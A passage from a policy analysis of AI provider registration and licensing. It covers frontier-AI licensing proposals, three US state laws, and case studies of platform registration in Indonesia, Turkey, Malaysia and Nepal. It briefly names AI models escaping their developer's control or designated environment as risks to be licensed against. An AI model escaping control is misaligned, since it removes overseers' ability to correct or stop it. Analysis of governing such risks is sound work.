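# Registration and licensing of AI providers: safety leverage and censorship risk

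## What registration and licensing are, and what they are meant to achieve

Governments use registration and licensing to keep track of companies that offer a service and to hold them to rules. Registration requires a company to give the government its identity, contact details and other set information before or while offering the service, but the company needs no approval. A licence is a permission that the government can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw, and operating without one is illegal. The English Parliament required licences for alehouses in 1552 to curb "abuses and disorders" (Brookings, *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, 2024). Since 2023, legislators and companies have argued over whether to require licences for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

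Supporters of licensing mostly want safety leverage, which is the power to make a provider make changes that lower the risk of serious harm. A provider is the company that offers a model to users, and is usually its developer. The harms supporters have in mind include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A government can get a company to file papers or delete a post without making anyone safer, so that power alone is not safety leverage.

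### From notification to licence

The lightest duty is notification, which requires a provider to tell an authority that something has happened, such as the release of a model or an accident the model caused. The authority gets only the company's own account, sometimes late. It can fine a company for failing to report, but a notification duty gives it no power to stop what the company does.

Registration gives the government a list of AI providers, their owners and their contact details. The government can then fine an unregistered provider or block its service by ordering network operators or app stores to cut off users in the country. Registration alone does not restrict what a provider may release.

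Some countries also require providers to have a local representative, a person or office in the country whom the authorities can serve with orders, fine or arrest. This adds little to the information the authorities get from registration, but it gives them someone they can enforce orders against. They can then press for the removal of one feature or one piece of content without blocking the whole service.

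When a government must approve each model, the provider submits the model or its test results and waits for permission to release it. The government learns what the model can do before the public has access to it, and can stop the release. China's filing rules for generative AI come close to this in practice. The US federal government restricted particular models in 2026 without any licensing statute. Where companies wait for an approval that no law requires, the practice is de facto licensing.

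A revocable licence applies to the company and stays in force over time. The government learns how the company works between releases through inspections and regular reports. If it withdraws the licence, it can stop everything the licence covers, including further training and the operation of a model already in use. This matters because a model can turn out to be dangerous months after a regulator has approved it.

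### Market states and home states

How much of this a government can carry out depends on where the company is. A market state is one where the service has users but the developer has no base. It can order an access block, and it can fine or arrest a local representative if the company has sent one. If the company has sent nobody, the state can only threaten to cut it off from local users, who may be worth a great deal to the company or almost nothing. In either case, the company continues to train its next model abroad.

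A home state is the country whose law governs the developer's company, staff and computing facilities. Its courts can order the company to stop, and its police can enter the building. It can act before a model is released, against dangers such as the theft of the model's parameters or the reckless use of a powerful model inside the company. A market state may write the same duties into its law, but it cannot check on its own whether the company has met them.

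### The case for licensing frontier AI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to a wide public in May 2023. He asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted by Brookings) and could revoke those licences. Microsoft's president soon made a similar call. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework for AI law that included licences for advanced models.

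Such proposals respond to the concern that lawsuits and fines come after an accident, and some accidents may be too large for a lawsuit to put right. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) therefore identifies three points at which a government could step in earlier: when the computing hardware is assembled, when the model is trained and when it is deployed to users. Smith, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, used Microsoft and OpenAI as the example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in them and another before offering the finished model to customers. A licence for deployment alone would come too late if a rival state had already stolen the model from a badly guarded data centre.

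The campaign group ControlAI has worked out who would need a licence in more detail. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences, with thresholds in FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations that a computer performs:

- A training licence for any developer that wants to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- A compute licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 such operations per second.
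- An application licence for developers that build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic unless the application makes the model significantly more capable.

Applicants for the training licence would submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Data centres would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Smith would add security conditions: limits on who can access the model, programmes against disloyal insiders, and hardware-based protection for the model's parameters.

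Smith also wants licences to depend on evaluations at regular intervals during training, before deployment, and continuously afterwards, and on red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its failures. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that the model behaves safely and fix any problems found in testing.

ControlAI goes much further than Smith on refusal and withdrawal. Its regulator could revoke licences, delete AI systems and pursue developers under criminal law, and a safety board could order a model's shutdown. Four prohibitions would apply even to models below the thresholds. They cover systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, systems without a robust argument for their safety, systems able to escape their designated environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI. The last prohibition would affect nearly every likely applicant.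 In July 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) observed that frontier developers were already trying hard to automate large parts of AI research. Enforcing the ban would stop the industry's central project, which is presumably what ControlAI intends, but that is a different task from checking models for defects.

The argument is weakest on testing. Smith conceded in January 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy and that leading developers kept finding new capabilities and safety problems after release. Progress since then has been uneven. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Without a reliable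 test, an authority has no good grounds for approving or refusing a model. It would have to build the tests itself, and Smith notes that the expertise to do so is mostly in companies and universities. The US Department of Commerce has some relevant experience in export controls, and the Department of Energy has some in the national laboratories, so Smith treats both as possible homes for a licensing body, alongside a new agency.

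### Objections, and a reply

Critics first asked where to draw the line. Most proposals use training compute, the number of operations that go into making a model, as a stand-in for danger. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, set the line at 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending longer on a question, and the far smaller o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below California's line. A threshold on training compute does not count the computing power a model uses while it answers.

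Even counting the operations is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to produce artificial training data, to carry out a training run that failed and had to restart, or to run a model that keeps learning after release. Different states could answer differently, and companies would have a reason to count in ways that keep them just under the threshold. The right threshold also changes over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports a projection that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful in mid-2026 to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

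Critics also complain that licences protect the companies that hold them. The Brookings article carries some weight on this point because its author, Tom Wheeler, chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. Broadcast licences were supposed to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but by Wheeler's account the industry gradually weakened those expectations until the licences mainly served their holders' business interests. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, written in the week of Altman's testimony by a group that campaigns against regulation, argued that OpenAI could afford to comply but a small startup could not.

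The comparison with radio is loose. A spectrum licence gives its holder a scarce frequency that others must leave alone, whereas an AI licence need not limit how many companies hold one, though compliance costs would still weigh more on newcomers. Wheeler's other lesson from radio, about unlicensed operators, applies better to AI. The commission had to hunt for pirate stations with direction-finding vehicles, and one that it closed consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler likewise expects "pirate AI", because anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters.

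Americans for Prosperity called licensing a "backhanded attempt to license speech". The group argued that a government that can close a company has a powerful tool for making it follow the government's preferences, and doubted that a chatbot built for conservatives would get a licence. In 2023 the group was speculating about a regulator that did not exist. But its concern is plausible, because a chatbot's output is mostly words, and a regulator that can refuse to license an unsafe model has to decide which words are unsafe.

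Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the first of these complaints by proposing to regulate large developers rather than individual models. The law would cover a company that had spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. Banks and insurers already work under company-level rules, since their products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the firm can make a safe product dangerous. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. The approach also covers risks unrelated to any one model's properties, such as the theft of an algorithm or sabotage by an employee, and regulators would not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

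It also helps small firms, because they stay below the threshold until they spend very large sums. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company could not easily escape the rules by splitting itself up, because courts and bank regulators have long known how to treat commonly controlled firms as one, and the split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They acknowledge that rules for the largest firms would miss dangerous capabilities if these spread to cheap models made by many developers, and say they have no very good answer to this problem.

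The proposal does nothing to reduce the risk to speech, and it could increase it. It would allow anything from publication duties to the site licences and constant inspection that nuclear plants face, and it doesn't recommend any particular point on that range. If a legislature chose the strictest rules, the government could shut down every product a company offers by withdrawing one licence. Tying the rules to companies makes a licence easier to administer, whether the government's purpose is good or bad.

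### What American states require now

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. They cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called this kind of combination a sensible intermediate step.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
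|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Filing needed to operate | None | Disclosure statement | Disclosure statement |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly |
| Approval before release | None | None | None |

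California's law belongs on the lowest step. As reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A report on each new model is due "before, or concurrently with" its deployment, so the state may not see the report until the model is released.

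New York goes a step further. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final form of the RAISE Act, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The contacts need not live in New York, so they are not local representatives in the full sense. The act gives the state no power to refuse a complete statement, suspend one or order a model off the market, so the requirement falls short of a licence, though it is worded like one. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

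The act sets larger penalties for violating its other duties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, from a large developer that withholds a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The penalty for breaking the framework comes closest to providing safety leverage, because it turns a voluntary promise into a duty. But the company writes the framework itself and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

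New York is still building the office that will run the scheme. When the state announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, the governor said that New York could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The act lets the office write rules to implement it and mentions extra reporting and publication duties, so a compulsory kill switch would probably need a new statute. Registration opened on 10 November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. CSIS, relying on outside estimates of training compute from May 2026, had concluded that the thresholds would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. This disagreement over whether Anthropic is covered lends some support to critics of compute thresholds.

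Illinois also requires a disclosure statement, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. Unlike the other two states, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the incident-reporting deadline as 72 hours, while CSIS, whose analysis ends before the governor signed the bill in July 2026, gives 15 days. If an auditor finds that a company has broken its promises, the attorney general can seek a fine, but neither of them decides whether a model is released. CSIS counts the Illinois law among the light-touch ones and finds no shutdown power in any of the three states' laws. The shutdown power in SB 1047 was among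 that bill's most disputed parts.

Crowell & Moring points out that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in these states can use. That includes practically every major developer in the world. In practice, the laws' reach varies by state. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, which can inspect or sue them there. For most developers, Illinois and New York are little more than markets. New York's act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it seems to exclude an unreleased model that runs entirely on computers elsewhere, even if it is dangerous.

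### Three questions for any licence

Whether a registration duty or a licence reduces danger depends on three things. The first is whether providers comply, rather than ignoring the rule or choosing market exit (leaving the country or never launching there). The second is whether compliance lowers the risk or only produces documents. The third is how much of the risk comes from licensed providers rather than from open-weight models, foreign services and developers too small for the rules to cover.

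The share of risk that a licence removes depends on three factors multiplied together, which are how much of the risk it covers, how much of that share comes from providers that comply, and how far compliance reduces the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of the risk in a country passes through providers that need a licence, that providers responsible for 90 per cent of that share comply, and that compliance halves the risk from each of them. The licence then removes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 27 per cent, of the total. A rule can therefore succeed by one measure and achieve little. If every company meets a duty to register but none changes its models or its security because of it, compliance is complete and the risk is not reduced.

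Raising one of the three factors can also lower the others. Stricter conditions should make compliance worth more, but they give providers a reason to leave and users a reason to turn to unlicensed alternatives. Any judgement of a licence should also consider a risk that the product of the three factors leaves out, which is that a government might use the same power for purposes other than safety.

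## When the threat of a block makes companies register

A market state's main threat against a company with no local staff is to block access to its service. Indonesia is a good test of how well this threat works, because its communications ministry has threatened dozens of services under a single regulation and blocked some of them.

### The company's calculation

In a simple model, a company registers when

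p × (1 − e) × L > c

Here p is the chance that the government carries out the block, and L is what the company would lose if it had no users left in the country. e is the share of that loss the company avoids because some users get round the block, for instance with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. The burden of complying, c, includes paying lawyers and staff and setting a precedent, since other governments may make the same demand once they see the company comply.

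The numbers in this example are invented. A full block would threaten $40 million of a company's annual income, though the company expects to keep a fifth of that through users with VPNs. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will impose the block. Complying would cost $1 million in staff and legal work and $9 million in concessions to other countries that copy the requirement.

| Situation | p | e | Expected loss from refusing | Cost of complying | Decision |
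|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | $16 million | $10 million | Register |
| More users get VPNs | 0.5 | 0.6 | $8 million | $10 million | Refuse |
| Government seldom acts on its threats | 0.2 | 0.2 | $6.4 million | $10 million | Refuse |
| Rule adds a duty to hand over user data | 0.5 | 0.2 | $16 million | $20 million | Refuse |
| Same duty, but the block is certain | 1 | 0.2 | $32 million | $20 million | Register |

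From the starting point, the company decides not to register if p falls below about 0.31, e rises above 0.5, L drops below $25 million or c goes above $16 million. The last row also shows that even a certain block will not make this company accept conditions that cost it more than $32 million. Filling in a form costs far less, but retraining a model or delaying its release everywhere could easily cost more than one mid-sized market is worth, because a developer usually sells much the same model in every country.

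The model omits timing and the link between p and L, both of which matter in practice. If a company can register after a block and get its users back ten days later, waiting costs the company in the example about $0.9 million, and it may never have to comply at all. Many companies will therefore probably wait until the last warning, or a little past it. A company with a very popular service loses more from a block, but the block also angers more voters, so the government may be less willing to impose it.

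Companies rarely publish their estimates of these quantities, and an analyst can fit the formula to almost any decision after the fact. The formula is more useful for predicting whether a company will become more or less likely to register when one of the terms changes.

### Indonesia's Ministerial Regulation 5

Indonesia's communications ministry issued Ministerial Regulation 5 on 16 November 2020, and it took effect eight days later, according to Makarim & Taira S.'s *New Regulation on Electronic System Organizers in the Private Sector* (2021). The regulation requires private "electronic system providers", domestic or foreign, to register before they operate in Indonesia. The category is broad enough to include social media, search engines, online shops, games and communications services, according to *Legal Analysis Indonesia Ministerial Regulation 5* (2021) by the British free-speech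 organisation ARTICLE 19.

Registration is free, so most of the burden of complying comes from the duties attached to it. A provider must appoint a contact person who lives in Indonesia and must give the ministry or the police access to its systems within five days of a request, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2021). The authorities can demand user data for criminal investigations without a court warrant, the South China Morning Post reported. After a takedown order, a provider has 24 hours to remove the content, or four hours in urgent cases, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Urgent cases include terrorism, child pornography and content that creates "public unrest", which could cover much political criticism. ARTICLE 19 warned that the contact person could face reprisals if the company refused an order.

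The threat was not very credible at first. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the ministry would block providers that had not registered by 24 May 2021. The ministry let that date pass, amended the regulation, and eventually enforced a deadline of 27 July 2022. About 200 foreign and 8,000 domestic providers met it, according to Global Voices (2022). The ministry then blocked at least eight websites, including Yahoo, the payment service PayPal and the gaming platform Steam.

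The PayPal block showed how a popular service can make a government hesitate. Freelancers and traders could not reach their money, and a hashtag calling on people to block the ministry trended on Twitter. Within days, the authorities said they would temporarily unblock some payment sites so that users could withdraw their funds and move to other services. But the ministry still required companies to register. PayPal, Yahoo, Steam and several other gaming services remained in breach of the law until they did so, according to *Indonesian government blocks Wikimedia logins* (Bri, Mitchsavl and colleagues, 2026), an article in a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers.

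These companies ignored a written deadline and registered only once they were blocked, as the timing argument would predict. By waiting, they lost some days of business and still had to register, but they could not have known that the ministry would act after missing its earlier date. Once it had acted, other companies had a reason to raise their estimate of p.

Bri and colleagues counted 779 foreign providers among the 16,255 on the register in March 2026, nearly four times the number of foreign providers at the 2022 deadline. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many foreign services Indonesians use. The regulation in principle covers an enormous number of websites, but the ministry pursues a few dozen at a time. In the first half of 2025 it warned 36 providers, seven of which still had not complied by 17 June, according to VOI's *Komdigi Returns To Commemorating 7 PSEs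 That Have Not Fulfilled Registration Obligations* (2025). (Komdigi is the ministry's short name, and PSE is the Indonesian abbreviation for a provider.) For a small foreign site that has never received a warning, p is probably close to zero.

### The letter to OpenAI

In November 2025 the ministry wrote to 25 more providers. VOI's *Komdigi Sends Letter to 25 Unregistered PSEs in Indonesia* lists them, including OpenAI for ChatGPT, the Wikimedia Foundation for Wikipedia, the file-storage company Dropbox, the language app Duolingo, three international hotel groups and several small Indonesian firms. *Indonesia threatens to block 25 electronic system providers* (Fajriadi, 2025) reports that Alexander Sabar, the official who supervises digital services, said the ministry could cut off access to them if they still failed to register.

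Almost three years before the ministry wrote to OpenAI, an official said it would do so if the company targeted the Indonesian market, according to Tempo's *Indonesian Kominfo Talks of ChatGPT and PSE Regulations* (2023). The official made the statement in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch.

It is unclear whether OpenAI then registered. Neither the company nor the ministry appears to have announced a registration, a refusal or a block. ChatGPT remained widely used in Indonesia, which was among the ten countries with the most ChatGPT users in September 2026, according to Harian Jogja's *Indonesia Masuk Top 10 Pengguna ChatGPT Dunia* (2026). OpenAI may have registered quietly, as hundreds of foreign companies have, or the ministry may have stopped pursuing the matter. If OpenAI did not register, the ministry treated it much more leniently than Wikimedia, which received a letter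 in the same round and had its login page blocked about three months later.

Indonesia's tax authority appointed OpenAI in November 2025 to collect value-added tax on its sales (Direktorat Jenderal Pajak, *Pajak Digital Capai RP44,55 Triliun, OpenAI Ditunjuk Sebagai Pemungut PPN PMSE*, 2025). This appointment does not count as registration under Regulation 5.

It is also unclear what registration would commit an AI company to. A takedown order suits a post or video that stays at one address until someone removes it. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so OpenAI could obey an order about a topic only by filtering ChatGPT's answers or changing the model's behaviour. That could make c higher for an AI provider than for a hotel chain, which has little content a ministry would want removed.

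Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds up their delivery, also received a letter. The ministry wanted its cooperation because, it said, more than 76 per cent of some 10,000 gambling sites it had blocked were using Cloudflare's services to hide their internet addresses, The Jakarta Post (2025) reported. Cloudflare's staff met the authorities and said the company was reviewing the law, but pointed out that it supplies infrastructure and does not directly curate content. A block on Cloudflare would have disrupted many lawful websites, which gave the government a reason not to impose one.

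### Wikimedia's registration

The Wikimedia Foundation, the American nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, is the best-documented case. It has no advertising revenue in Indonesia, so what it would lose in a block (L) is readers and volunteer editors. The burden of registering (c) is mostly the risk that the government would use the registration to demand edits or editors' identities. The foundation had said that the rule on content causing public unrest "departs from international human rights norms".

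The ministry asked Wikimedia on 14 November 2025 to register and extended the deadline more than once. According to ANTARA (2026), Indonesia's state news agency, the ministry said that Wikimedia missed the new deadlines too and did not answer a 28 January notice about a planned block.

On 25 February 2026, the ministry ordered internet providers to block auth.wikimedia.org, the address through which users log in. Anyone could still read Wikipedia or edit it without an account. Editors who were already logged in stayed logged in until their sessions expired, but nobody else in Indonesia could log in or create an account. The block put pressure on the foundation's most committed volunteers without affecting the millions of readers who might have complained. Some of them could get round the block. In the comments under Bri and colleagues' article, an Indonesian editor wrote that the local communities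 were passing on instructions, but doubted that casual users would bother with a VPN just to log in.

The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that Indonesians also lost access to Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's library of images and other media, on 25 March, until the ministry restored it the same day. The newspaper also reported the ministry's claim that registered services go on a whitelist that protects them from mistaken blocks. If the whitelist works, it gives a company a small benefit from registering to weigh against c.

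On 15 April, the ministry gave Wikimedia a final seven days to register and threatened to block all its websites, including Wikipedia. They met on 23 April, a day after the deadline, and two days later the foundation agreed to register (Indra and Uli, 2026, *Wikimedia complies with govt's registration after blackout threat*). It registered the Wikipedia app on 30 April, but an error on the government's registration site delayed the website's registration. On 5 May, Sabar said that the registration was complete and that the ministry was restoring access (Parjiati and Martina, 2026, *Govt Restores Access to Wikimedia Following Registration*). *Indonesian editors, you shall return!* (Bri, Mitchsavl and colleagues, 2026) reported on 22 May that editors could log in again. The login block had lasted at least 69 days.

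Wikimedia says that, in return for registering, the ministry sent Wikimedia's lawyers a written assurance that the government cannot use the registration as a legal basis for moderating content or disclosing data in ways that would undermine the projects' volunteer-run model. The foundation also said it would keep reviewing each request for removal or data against legal procedure and international human rights standards, according to VOI's *Wikimedia Foundation Has Registered PSE, Komdigi Unblocks Wikipedia* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Wikimedia completes Indonesia registration under threat of ban* (2026) reports that the ministry did not respond when the news agency AFP asked for comment.

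The assurance may offer less protection than it seems to. As Wikimedia describes it, the letter limits what the government can do on the basis of the registration. But the takedown and data-access powers come from Regulation 5 itself, so a later official could rely on the regulation instead. The wording also does not rule out demands that the ministry thinks would not undermine the volunteer model. The ministry has also changed how it describes registration. In announcing the November letters, Sabar called it "not merely administrative" and an instrument of digital sovereignty, but in April 2026 the ministry told Wikimedia that registering was a mere administrative process.

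Both sides of the inequality changed between February and the end of April. The ministry raised L by threatening to cut off readers as well as editors, and it had already shown with the login page that it would act. The letter lowered c. Nobody outside the foundation can tell which change mattered more. Wikimedia seems to have bargained, and to have been able to do so partly because a full block of Wikipedia would have embarrassed the government. A company with less public sympathy might have had to register without such a letter.

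### Reddit's return and the 2026 warnings

Reddit held out for far longer. Indonesia blocked it in 2015, five years before Regulation 5, over content that broke the country's censorship rules. For the next 11 years, Indonesians could generally reach it only through a VPN or by changing their device's DNS settings. Because the block was already in place, p was effectively 1. In the model's terms, Reddit behaved as though Indonesian users were worth less than the cost of removing the content the government objected to.

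The ministry restored access to Reddit in July 2026. ANTARA's *Indonesia lifts 11-year Reddit ban after regulatory compliance* (2026) reported that Reddit had introduced geoblocking, which hides material from users in one country, and had removed content that the government classed as illegal, mostly gambling and pornography. Geoblocking lowers c, because the company can satisfy one government without changing what the rest of the world sees. Reddit may also have come to value the Indonesian market more. It had still not registered when access returned, and Sabar said that it still had to. The ministry had blocked Wikipedia's logins over a missing registration but unblocked Reddit without one, which suggests that it cares more about content than registration. A three-day block on the Internet Archive in May 2025 supports this interpretation. The ministry reportedly lifted it once the library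 had removed what the government called harmful content, according to Yachmeneva and Xynou's *Indonesia blocked access to the Internet Archive* (2025).

In July 2026 the ministry sent warning letters to another 25 providers, including the exercise app Strava, according to CNN Indonesia's *Strava dan 24 PSE Belum Registrasi, Terancam Diblokir Komdigi* (2026). It wrote to 25 more on 16 September. By the end of the month, 16 of these had registered and two others, including the e-commerce company Shopify, had promised to. The ministry gave the remaining seven until 1 October, according to Roshali's *Belum Mendaftar, 7 PSE Ini Terancam Diblokir Komdigi* (2026).

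Sixteen registrations in under two weeks is a quick response, but 23 of the 25 companies were Indonesian, according to *25 PSE Privat Terancam Diblokir jika Tak Daftar ke Komdigi, Apa Saja?* (Almira, 2026). An Indonesian shipping or property firm would lose most of its business if its home country blocked it, and it need not worry about setting a precedent abroad. With L so high and c so low, it would register even if it thought a block unlikely. The September figures are therefore weak evidence of how a frontier AI developer in California would respond.

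### Turkey's stepped penalties

Turkey pressured large foreign social networks, in escalating stages, to appoint a local representative. Its model was Germany's NetzDG, a 2017 law on illegal online content that also requires large platforms to name someone to receive official demands. EFF, an American digital-rights group, describes Indonesia's regulation as another variant of the German law.

The Turkish law took effect in October 2020 for networks with more than a million daily users in the country. A network that didn't appoint a local representative faced a fine of 10 million lira, then another of 30 million, together worth roughly $5 million at the time. After that, the authorities could ban Turkish businesses from advertising on it. If it still hadn't complied three months later, a court could halve its bandwidth, and later cut it by up to 90 per cent, which would make the service almost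 unusable. If the network then complied, three-quarters of its fines were cancelled and the other penalties lifted.

Turkey fined Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok in November 2020 and again in December. YouTube agreed to appoint a representative soon after the second fine, and TikTok followed. Facebook agreed on 18 January 2021, the day before the authorities imposed advertising bans on Twitter, its video app Periscope and the image-sharing site Pinterest. Twitter waited until March to announce that it would set up a legal entity in Turkey, shortly before the authorities could have asked a court to slow its traffic.

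The fines were tiny for companies of this size, so the later steps probably did the most to make them register. The advertising ban is a clever penalty for the government to use because a VPN can restore a user's access to a blocked site, but it can't bring back Turkish advertisers, who would be breaking the law, so e is close to zero. Users barely notice the ban, so it provokes less anger than a block and the government has less reason to hold back. It would affect an AI service funded by subscriptions much less than it affected Twitter, although a ban on payments from Turkish customers could have a similar effect.

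Turkey expanded its demands in October 2022, when amendments required the representatives of the largest networks to have full authority to act for them and allowed bandwidth cuts of up to 90 per cent for withholding user data in certain criminal investigations. Companies that had set up an office to end one dispute were then easier to pressure in the next. When a company estimates c, it has to include demands that the government has not yet made.

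### Malaysia's platform licence

Malaysia's requirement covers fewer companies and is called a licence. Since 1 January 2025, social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country have needed a licence from its communications regulator. Operating without one is a crime, with a fine of up to 500,000 ringgit (about $110,000) and up to five years in prison. Companies obtain this "class licence" by registering each year, without an individual assessment, so in practice it is closer to registration than to a licence in the strict sense.

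TikTok and the Chinese messaging service WeChat had their licences when the rule took effect, and Telegram and Meta followed. Google questioned whether the category fitted YouTube and did not apply. X (formerly Twitter) said it had fewer than the eight million Malaysian users at which a licence was required. This let it stay out without openly defying the government, which would have had to dispute X's count to require a licence.

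The government did not block either service for lacking a licence. From 1 January 2026, it began treating every service above the threshold as licensed, including YouTube, whether or not the company had applied. This removed the choice that the model describes, because a company above the threshold can no longer refuse to become a licensee. It can still refuse an order, so the regulator still needs a penalty that the company takes seriously. The number of licensed platforms in Malaysia now depends only on how many are large, so it cannot be used to measure cooperation.

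### What the governments obtained

All three governments got the larger platforms to accept some form of accountability. Indonesia has a register with names and contacts, and a channel for takedown orders and data requests. Turkey has representatives whom its courts can reach, and Malaysia has a set of companies subject to its licence conditions. These are real gains for an authority that previously had to write to a general address in California with no assurance of a reply. As Sabar says, quoted by Parjiati and Martina, registration "clarifies the responsible parties".

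The governments promised more than that. The Indonesian ministry says registration protects the public, and it has named online gambling as a harm it wants to reduce. Its statements on the companies it warned contain no before-and-after figures for gambling losses, fraud or abuse. The 76 per cent figure for Cloudflare describes the problem before any registration. Even if Cloudflare registered and dropped every gambling site the ministry named, the operators could move to another company, so measuring the effect would require data on how much Indonesians gamble, not how many sites Cloudflare serves. Removal counts, such as an Indonesian total of 4.1 million items reported by ANTARA, don't show whether harm has fallen either, because they rise when officials work harder and also when people post more illegal material.

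Reddit is the clearest case of pressure changing a service: Indonesian users can no longer see some content that used to be available. But that change followed a block over content, and Reddit had not yet registered. Registration also makes it easier for governments to pursue other aims. In October 2025, Indonesia briefly suspended TikTok's registration because the company would not hand over information about anti-government protests.

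An AI developer that registered under Regulation 5 would not have to test a model for dangerous capabilities or protect its parameters from theft. The ministry would have to change the rule to require either, which would raise c from the cost of filing a form and naming a contact person to the cost of running a safety programme or delaying a launch. Companies have accepted the cheaper requirements after a letter or a few weeks of blocking, but that gives no reason to think that Indonesia, Turkey or Malaysia could get them to accept the more expensive ones by the same means.

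## When companies refuse or leave

A block also hurts the country that imposes it. Traders lose the pages they sell from, phone companies lose data traffic, public agencies lose a way to reach people, and voters know the government is responsible. A company that expects this pressure to make the government back down has a reason to wait instead of registering.

How long the company can afford to wait depends on how much money it loses each day. In the invented example above, a block costs the company $32 million a year, or about $88,000 a day, while complying costs $10 million. Waiting is cheaper if the government gives way within about 114 days. The block's effect on the government is harder to measure because it mostly hurts other people, who may put up with it or turn against the government.

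### Nepal's registration directive

Nepal published its rules for social media on 27 November 2023. According to the Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks shutdowns, any company operating a platform had to register with the communications ministry, which could ban unregistered platforms. Existing platforms had three months to register. Each platform needed a contact point in Nepal, and those with more than 100,000 users also needed a resident complaints officer and a compliance officer, according to the law firm Prime Law Nepal. Platforms had 24 hours to remove anything a ministry unit judged inappropriate. The rules also barred users from using anonymous accounts or liking prohibited posts.

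The government blocked TikTok the same month, saying it threatened social harmony. It lifted the block in August 2024 after TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, pledged to comply, as Prasain reported in *Only Hamro Patro, X respond as Nepal blocks 26 social media platforms* (2025). By April 2025 TikTok was one of only three services on the register. The phone company Ncell said the nine-month block had cost telecom companies around 5 billion rupees (roughly $37 million). This is the industry's own figure and leaves out what traders and advertisers lost.

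Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, did not register. In April 2025 its representatives told the ministry that it would follow Nepal's laws but had no obligation to register under a directive, according to Baral (2025), in *Ain Meta's reply, the ministry is studying the pros and cons*. A cabinet can issue a directive without a vote in parliament. After the deadline passed, the ministry began studying how a block would affect the country, and the minister talked about giving Meta one last chance. The government issued five public notices between November 2023 and the final deadline, according to Asia News Network's *Nepal’s social media ban explained in six questions*. Each time the government let a deadline pass, the companies had more reason to expect it to do so again.

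The Supreme Court then strengthened the government's position. In September 2024 nine of its judges had ruled in a contempt case against a news website, and the full text of the ruling came out on 16 August 2025. The judges wrote that platforms "should be mandatorily registered with the competent authority before operation", as quoted in The Kathmandu Post's *How top court helped government implement social media blockage* (2025). On 3 September, in a separate case, two judges allowed the government to stop unregistered platforms.

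Bahab (2025), in *Nepal government misinterprets Supreme Court order to ban social media platforms*, argues that the judges in the main ruling wanted parliament to pass a law and create a regulator with some independence, like the country's Press Council. The ministry had instead made itself the regulator. The ruling gives Bahab some support. It told the government to make "appropriate legal arrangements", and the passages that the Kathmandu Post quotes do not order a block. But the judges did say plainly that registration should be compulsory.

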